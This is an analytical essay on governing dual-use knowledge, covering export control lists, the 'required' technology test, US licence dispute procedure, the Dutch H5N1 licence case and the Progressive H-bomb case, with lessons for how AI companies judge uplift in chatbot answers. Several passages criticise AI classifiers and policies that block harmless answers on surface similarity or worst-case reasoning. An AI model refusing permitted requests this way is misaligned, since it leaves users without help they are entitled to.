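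President Trump signed the 2025 order on 5 May, a day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. It paused federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible in certain ways. It also gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. That deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy. The order defines dangerous research by seven possible outcomes, several of which closely resemble the Fink categories of two decades earlier.

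### Would another committee agree?

A system that relies on hundreds of local committees works well only if the committees judge similar projects similarly. *Mapping variation* calls data on reviewers' judgments critical to improving the process, but most of the published evidence is about how institutions organise their reviews and reveals little about whether they reach the same verdicts.

Gillum and colleagues surveyed biosafety and biosecurity staff in spring 2024, before the new policy came out, and analysed 520 responses from the United States. Among those who answered the relevant question, 52% at academic institutions, 40% at government institutions and 28% at commercial ones said they also reviewed experiments that the federal policy did not cover. The same experiment could therefore get a security review at a university and none at a company, even if reviewers at both would have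 agreed about it. Respondents described their own workplaces, and many skipped questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Research ethics offers a more direct test. In England, a national authority coordinates 67 committees that review research on people, and it sometimes gives several of them the same project. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, compare the minutes and propose a score:

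consistency = top themes ÷ all themes identified

If the minutes contain 20 themes and five of them are top themes, the score is 0.25. The score is a useful measure of whether committees notice the same problems, but it doesn't measure whether they reach the same decision. The two groups on the NSABB, for example, discussed much the same issues but voted in opposite ways. To test agreement on verdicts, a government would have to send one project to several committees, record each committee's decision before they conferred and calculate a kappa. The English exercise shows that sending the same project to several committees is practical.

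### From a paper to an AI answer

The NSABB first recommended publishing the conclusions without the methods, as a sensible answer to a risky question would. The recommendation failed partly because the government had no system for giving the methods to people with a legitimate need. AI companies have begun to build such a system with their trusted access programmes. They can also copy the board's practice of publishing the minority's reasons next to the majority's. The two lists show that the members disagreed about what the paper would enable, which a verdict of "publish" alone would have hidden.

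Publication review is too slow for judging individual AI exchanges. A journal can take weeks over a paper, and in March 2012 the board spent two days on two manuscripts. At that rate, reviewing the 5,095 flags in the earlier example of 10 million exchanges would take about 14 years. Companies can still use this kind of deliberation to write their rules and settle a few representative cases.

An editor also knows who wrote a paper and can ask questions. Fouchier and Kawaoka explained their results to the board, revised their manuscripts and changed several members' minds. A chatbot user whose question sets off a classifier usually has no chance to explain or persuade anyone. A manuscript also stays the same while people discuss it, whereas a chatbot user can ask for the missing detail in the next message.

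Journals also use a different baseline from AI companies. A research paper is supposed to contain something new, so editors can ask what it would add to public knowledge. Most AI answers add nothing to science, so nearly all of them would pass if judged by editors' usual defence, that the information is already public. But sorting and correcting public facts can also provide uplift, which journals have had little reason to assess.

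Publication is also harder to control than an AI model's answers. A printed paper is permanent, and an author whose paper a journal refuses can post it online as a preprint. According to *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, one analysis found that only 68% of preprint servers did any screening before posting. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* reports that publishers and editors who met in September 2025 also saw these other routes as a weakness and called for more consistent assessment. An AI company decides alone what its own model will answer, though a refused user may turn to a rival's model or to one that anyone can download.

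That control makes the company's mistakes easier to correct but also multiplies them. An editor who misjudges a paper makes one mistake, even if thousands of people read it, while a company that writes a bad rule repeats the mistake in every conversation the rule covers until somebody notices and changes it.

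## What export control and secrecy law show

Journal editors can send a virology paper to virologists, but the officials who license exports or mark documents secret often have no training in the science, and they can't consult a specialist for every case. They rely mostly on lists, legal definitions and earlier expert decisions, much as a generalist reviewer relies on a rubric.

### Lists of dangerous things

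Many governments take their export control lists from the Australia Group, more than 40 countries that have coordinated their controls on chemical and biological technology since 1984. Members agree on which dual-use chemicals, biological agents and equipment to control, but each country decides its own licence applications. *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) describes the commitment as informal and reports that members extended it in 2002 from goods to information and knowledge. The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons and closely related chemicals with few peaceful uses, while Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large quantities.

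A list makes an official's job much easier. Someone who knows no chemistry can compare the name on a form with the names on the list, without having to estimate uplift or guess what the buyer intends. Two officials will usually reach the same answer, and an exporter can check the list before applying.

Lists work less well for anything new. When the virus that causes COVID-19 appeared, it was unclear whether existing export controls covered it. Millett and Rutten (2020), in *COVID-19, SARS-CoV-2, and Export Controls*, attribute this to lists that depend on how biologists name and group viruses, and discuss basing them on genetic sequence, disease or function instead. A list based on function would cover more unfamiliar organisms, but officials would need an expert to tell them what a new organism can do.

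A list can also be based on the wrong danger. The European Union's entry for bird flu depended partly on how severely a virus affects chickens. By September 2013, the H7N9 strain had infected 135 people in China and killed 43 of them. Ron Fouchier, the Dutch virologist whose H5N1 paper had divided the US advisory board, said the EU list did not include H7N9. In CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013), he also complained that the list covers too much, and that hundreds of papers a year would need a licence if governments applied it to publications.

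The weapons treaties avoid these gaps by basing their bans on purpose. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as medicine or farming, and holds a type and quantity that fit that use. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The nerve agent used in the 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, belonged to a family that was not yet on the schedules, but the convention already banned its use as a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention similarly bans agents in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes".

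Export law has catch-all rules for items that are not on a control list. An EU exporter needs a licence even for an ordinary item if the exporter knows, or the authorities have said, that the buyer wants it for a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

These rules cover new substances, but somebody has to find out the purpose. Enemark notes that it can be hard to tell whether work on a pathogen has a peaceful justification, because so much medical research involves pathogens. Anthropic's investigators had the same difficulty with their five biology projects. Governments therefore use a list for routine cases and a purpose test for the few where they have some information about the buyer.

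### Which knowledge is "required"

US export rules cover information as well as goods. For many items on the control list, the only technology controlled is the technology "required" to make them. *Part 772*, published by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defines "required" technology as the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance.

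In the bureau's example, the government controls a product if it runs at 400 MHz or faster. Technologies A, B and C can produce a version that runs at up to 399 MHz, and adding D and E lets it reach 400. Only D and E are "required", so a company can export A, B and C without the licence that covers technology for the controlled product.

Like uplift, this test compares what is possible with and without a piece of knowledge. But it makes the comparison for the product, while uplift makes it for a person. The two can give opposite answers. Suppose a manufacturer needs all five technologies:

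| What the manufacturer already has | What someone supplies | Can they now make the product? | Is it "required" technology? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | D and E | Yes | Yes |
| B, C, D and E | A | Yes | No |
| Nothing | D and E | No | Yes |

An uncontrolled technology determines the outcome in the second row, while a controlled one has no effect in the third. The test's main practical advantage is that an official can apply it without knowing anything about the recipient. Someone still has to know the technology well enough to separate D and E from the rest.

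The test is also harder to apply in biology, where the entries name organisms and have no numerical threshold like 400 MHz. General laboratory technique would probably be uncontrolled, since people also need it for harmless work. Yet most of the novices in Active Site's trial failed at general technique, so the test may leave uncontrolled the help that beginners need most.

The bureau applies the phrase "peculiarly responsible" to equipment too. A garage door opener sends a coded signal, and so does some controlled equipment for setting off explosives. The bureau explains that the opener does not count as specially designed for that purpose, because it lacks the properties that set the controlled equipment apart. A classifier that blocks an answer for sharing a few words with a dangerous one makes the same mistake as a regulator who restricts the opener for sending a coded signal.

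One part of the rules does consider the recipient. "Build-to-print" technology is information that lets an "inherently capable end user" make an item from drawings, without further help and without learning the design process. A beginner could do little with the same drawings. Careful evaluators similarly specify who would receive an answer.

### Why publication changes the answer

Published information and fundamental research are largely exempt from US export control. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* updated both definitions. Information counts as published once the public can get it and is free to share it. Research counts as fundamental if scientists would ordinarily publish and share the results and have not accepted limits on doing so for commercial or security reasons.

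The first exemption sets a baseline with a clear cutoff. It applies if an official finds the information in a library, however scattered or hard to understand the material is. A judge of uplift would also have to ask whether the recipient could have found the material, recognised the correct parts and combined them.

*A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis* notes that in the United States, research information that isn't openly published becomes subject to export control, so even discussing it with someone abroad would need a licence. The exemption therefore has the odd result that a cautious scientist may need a licence to tell one trusted foreign colleague something they could publish to the whole world without permission. Trusted access programmes do the opposite, letting trusted people see information that is withheld from the public.

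### How departments settle a dispute over a licence

When an exporter applies for a licence, the bureau examines the item, its stated use, the reliability of everyone involved and any available intelligence. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can review any application. For chemical and biological cases, they can consult through a group called the Shield, which the State Department chairs. The Shield also examines unlisted items when the destination country, user or use is a concern.

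The departments often have different concerns, so BIS's *Part 750* sets a timetable for resolving their disagreements.

| Stage | Who acts | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check and referral | The bureau | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations | Each reviewing department | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | The chair decides alone | 14 | 53 |
| Time to appeal | Any department that disagrees | 5 | 58 |
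| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 11 | 69 |
| Time to appeal | The head of a dissenting department | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Its members, by majority vote, with the Commerce Secretary as chair | 11 | 85 |
| Time to appeal to the President | The head of a dissenting department | 5 | 90 |

The stages add up to 90 days, the limit for resolving an application or sending it to the President. Cases can take longer because time doesn't count toward the limit while officials wait for more information from the applicant, check a foreign buyer or seek assurances from another government. BIS's *Operating Committee (OC)* describes the 14 days for the chair's decision as an average, so some decisions presumably take longer.

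The procedure limits weak objections in several ways. A department that recommends refusal must give its reasons and cite the law behind them. If it gives no recommendation within 30 days, the bureau treats it as having no objection. The first appeal must come from a senior official appointed by the President, and later ones from the head of the department, so a department has to care a good deal about a case to take it to the highest level. Representatives of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA's nonproliferation centre take part in the advisory committee but do not vote, which partly separates supplying evidence from making the decision.

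The procedure guarantees a decision, but not a well-informed one. The people furthest from the technical work settle the hardest cases, and nothing in the timetable requires a chemist or biologist to take part. A majority vote of departments reflects their different responsibilities at least as much as their assessment of the evidence.

Export license applicants have more rights than chatbot users. They can give information to the Operating Committee in person. Before refusing a license, the bureau must explain its legal basis, give its specific reasons as far as security allows, and say what changes might lead it to reconsider. The applicant then has 20 days to reply. But a former chair of the Operating Committee writes in an article from the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims that the closed-door process does little to help companies work out which sales to pursue, even when the parties or uses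 resemble those in earlier cases.

### The Dutch licence for a bird flu paper

In 2012, the Dutch government applied export control to Fouchier's paper on H5N1. Many officials had wanted to block the paper but had no other legal means, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). A 2009 EU regulation listed the virus and controlled related technology, including information sent abroad electronically. Sending the paper to *Science*, an American journal, therefore counted as an export. Fouchier applied for a licence under protest. The maximum penalty for deliberately exporting the paper without one was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

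On 23 April, the government brought together 30 experts in health, science, security and nonproliferation, including Fouchier, Kawaoka and representatives of both journals. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), a letter to the lower house of parliament, the meeting was not meant to reach conclusions or make recommendations. The experts supplied arguments for a decision that remained with ministers.

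Four days later, the state secretary responsible, Henk Bleker, granted the licence. He told parliament in a letter that day that he had taken into account the US advisory board's favourable advice and the American government's acceptance of it (Bleker 2012, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*). The Dutch approval therefore rested partly on a split vote of the American board, so it was not a fully independent second opinion. An error by the board could have carried over into the Dutch decision.

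Kawaoka's paper appeared on 2 May and Fouchier's on 22 June. The European Society for Virology's *ESV letter on Gain of function GOF research in Virology* (2015) attributes the gap to the export licence. The licence probably contributed, but Fouchier had it before Kawaoka's paper came out, and he also had to make further revisions.

Fouchier's employer, Erasmus Medical Center, went to court over whether he had needed a licence. The hospital relied on the EU regulation's exemptions for information in the public domain and for basic scientific research. It argued that the methods were already well known and that the team only wanted to understand how the virus spreads among mammals. The government replied that known methods can still produce new results, and that the individual experiments had practical aims even if the project as a whole was fundamental research.

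In September 2013, the district court in Haarlem sided with the government. It held that the regulation existed mainly to prevent the spread of weapons, so judges should read its exemptions narrowly. The court found that the team had made choices that led to new findings, and it took the willingness of *Science* to publish them as a sign that they were new. It also considered making the virus airborne a practical goal, and said that scientists may not decide for themselves whether their work is basic research.

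The court was right that a collection of known methods can yield something new. But if a journal's interest shows that a paper is not yet public, hardly any original research could use the public domain exemption before publication, which is when researchers need the exemption. The line between basic and practical research is also hard to draw. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch political scientist interviewed by Arms Control Law, doubted whether purely fundamental research still exists in the life sciences. He noted that Fouchier had sometimes called his work fundamental and sometimes called it a way to prevent bird flu.

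The appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in 2015 without deciding any of these questions. Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it, so he had suffered no damage that a court could put right, and the lower court should not have heard the case. Van der Bruggen said people generally assumed a licence was still necessary. A scientist who wanted a court to settle these questions would have to sue before applying, or after a refusal. The government had also rejected a proposal for an independent commission to advise scientists, saying its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise.

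Enemark thinks the government had too few options. It could only refuse the licence or allow full publication, although nobody had reliable data on the risks or a common scale for comparing them with the benefits. He proposes a third option, a permit to send the full findings to named scientists who need them. This resembles trusted access, but the government would also send the findings to diplomats from every country in the Biological Weapons Convention, so that nobody could accuse it of hiding weapons research. This weakens the proposal because a very large group would receive information that is too dangerous to publish.

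### Classification guides

Secrecy law separates expert decisions from their everyday use more openly. In the United States, a limited number of officials may decide that information is secret in the first place. With advice from specialists, they record their decisions in a classification guide, which lists topics with a secrecy level and release time for each. Many more people, trained to use the guide but not necessarily in the science, then mark new documents by finding the matching entry.

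A watch company could write a guide of this kind for a model it has not yet launched:

| Information | Marking |
|---|---|
| The company is developing a new watch | Public |
| The case is made of steel | Public |
| How many seconds the watch loses in a day | Secret until launch |
| Who supplies the mainspring | Secret until launch |

A clerk who knows nothing about watches can correctly mark a memo that gives the daily loss as two seconds. But no entry covers a memo that says the watch keeps good time under water, so the clerk has to guess or ask. A clerk who guesses will probably lean towards secrecy, since clerks may lose their jobs for releasing a secret but may never hear about it if they mark too much secret.

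US rules allow officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that the separate facts do not. Such combinations are even harder to judge than single facts. A classification guide can list those its writers foresee, but recognising a new one takes the expertise that the guide was meant to replace. The indicators that US nuclear officials gave Anthropic for its classifier worked much like a guide, because experts made the judgments in advance for other people to apply.

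Auditors can check how well people apply a guide by re-marking a sample of their documents, but the error rate depends on which mistakes the auditors count. Suppose they find mistakes in 60 of 200 documents, of which 50 only lack a release date and 10 have the wrong level of secrecy. The error rate is 30% for all mistakes but 5% for the secrecy level, the decision that matters most. Both rates measure how faithfully people applied the expert judgment in the guide. A separate check is needed to determine whether that judgment protected the right information.

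### Experts on both sides of the *Progressive* case

In 1979, a US judge had to decide whether a magazine could print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written it for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, using what he said were public sources. The magazine sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the facts. The department's director of classification and another official concluded that a significant portion was secret. They offered to help rewrite that portion, the magazine declined, and the government sued.

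The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the same information, that other countries already had it or could get it, and that the US Constitution protects the press from censorship before publication. The government replied that some of the material had never appeared in print. It also argued that it could classify even public facts if someone combined them in a way that threatened immediate and irreparable harm.

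Each side produced sworn statements from scientists. The physicist Hans Bethe wrote for the government that the public literature did not contain the concepts in the article. One of the magazine's experts cited an article by Bethe as a source. Not every witness had the background to judge the physics. One government witness, in the excerpts printed as *The United States vs. The Progressive*, begins by saying he is not trained as a scientist.

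The judge, Robert Warren, considered appointing his own panel of experts but decided that it would only add more opinions to both sides. In his ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) wrote that "wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals can hold diametrically opposite opinions" on the issues. A panel could still have been useful for narrower questions of fact, such as whether a particular passage had already appeared in print. Experts who disagree about the danger may well agree on the answers to those questions.

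Warren ruled for the government. He found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources, and held that even the public parts depended partly on Morland's skill in asking the right questions and separating relevant facts from irrelevant ones. He thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive approaches and build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb also requires a large industry and many capable scientists.

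Warren's reasoning is close to a judgment of uplift. He named a recipient, considered what the recipient already had, and counted sorted public information as help. He measured the help in time saved. Saving time matters only if the country would otherwise have failed or if delay itself has value, and Warren argued that delay does have value.

One of his other arguments is weaker. He answered the claim that the information was easy to find by noting that only five countries had built such a bomb in 26 years. But he had already accepted that building one takes a large industry, which could explain the small number even if every detail had been public.

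Warren finally decided the case on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but later courts could correct the mistake, while wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war, which nobody could correct. AI companies use the same reasoning to justify blocking too much. Its weakness is that a large enough disaster can outweigh almost any objection, even when the article has only a tiny chance of contributing to it, and Warren did not estimate that chance.

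Warren tried to avoid a ruling. The Federation of American Scientists had urged the parties to settle out of court and warned that recombinant DNA might one day raise the same problem. Warren offered the parties a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge, which would have had ten days to work on the disputed passages. The mediation did not go ahead, and he issued a preliminary injunction against publishing the passages.

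The injunction lasted about six months. The government gave up the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, and the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). The magazine published the article in November, according to Parker's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* (2009). No higher court decided whether Warren had judged the evidence correctly.

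### Where the comparison with AI answers fails

Export officials usually know who will receive an item and what the recipient says it is for. They can check the buyer, attach conditions to a licence and revoke it later. An AI company has similar information about members of a trusted access programme but very little about an ordinary chatbot user, so catch-all rules that depend on knowing the purpose would rarely apply to a single question.

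Licensing and secrecy officials, like journals, deal with fairly fixed things, such as a machine or a drawing. A list entry or a line in a guide describes a topic, but the uplift from a chatbot may come from an explanation that it adapts to the person asking.

Much of this law is also about states and companies that already have factories and trained staff. For them, the decisive knowledge may well be the last specialised piece, which the "required" test is meant to identify. A novice is more likely to lack ordinary skills that no government would try to control.

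A government usually has to cite a law when it restricts information, and those it restricts can often challenge the decision in court, as Erasmus Medical Center and *The Progressive* both did. An AI company can write its own rules for refusing to answer and change them within weeks, whereas the Dutch courts spent years on one licence without settling the main question.
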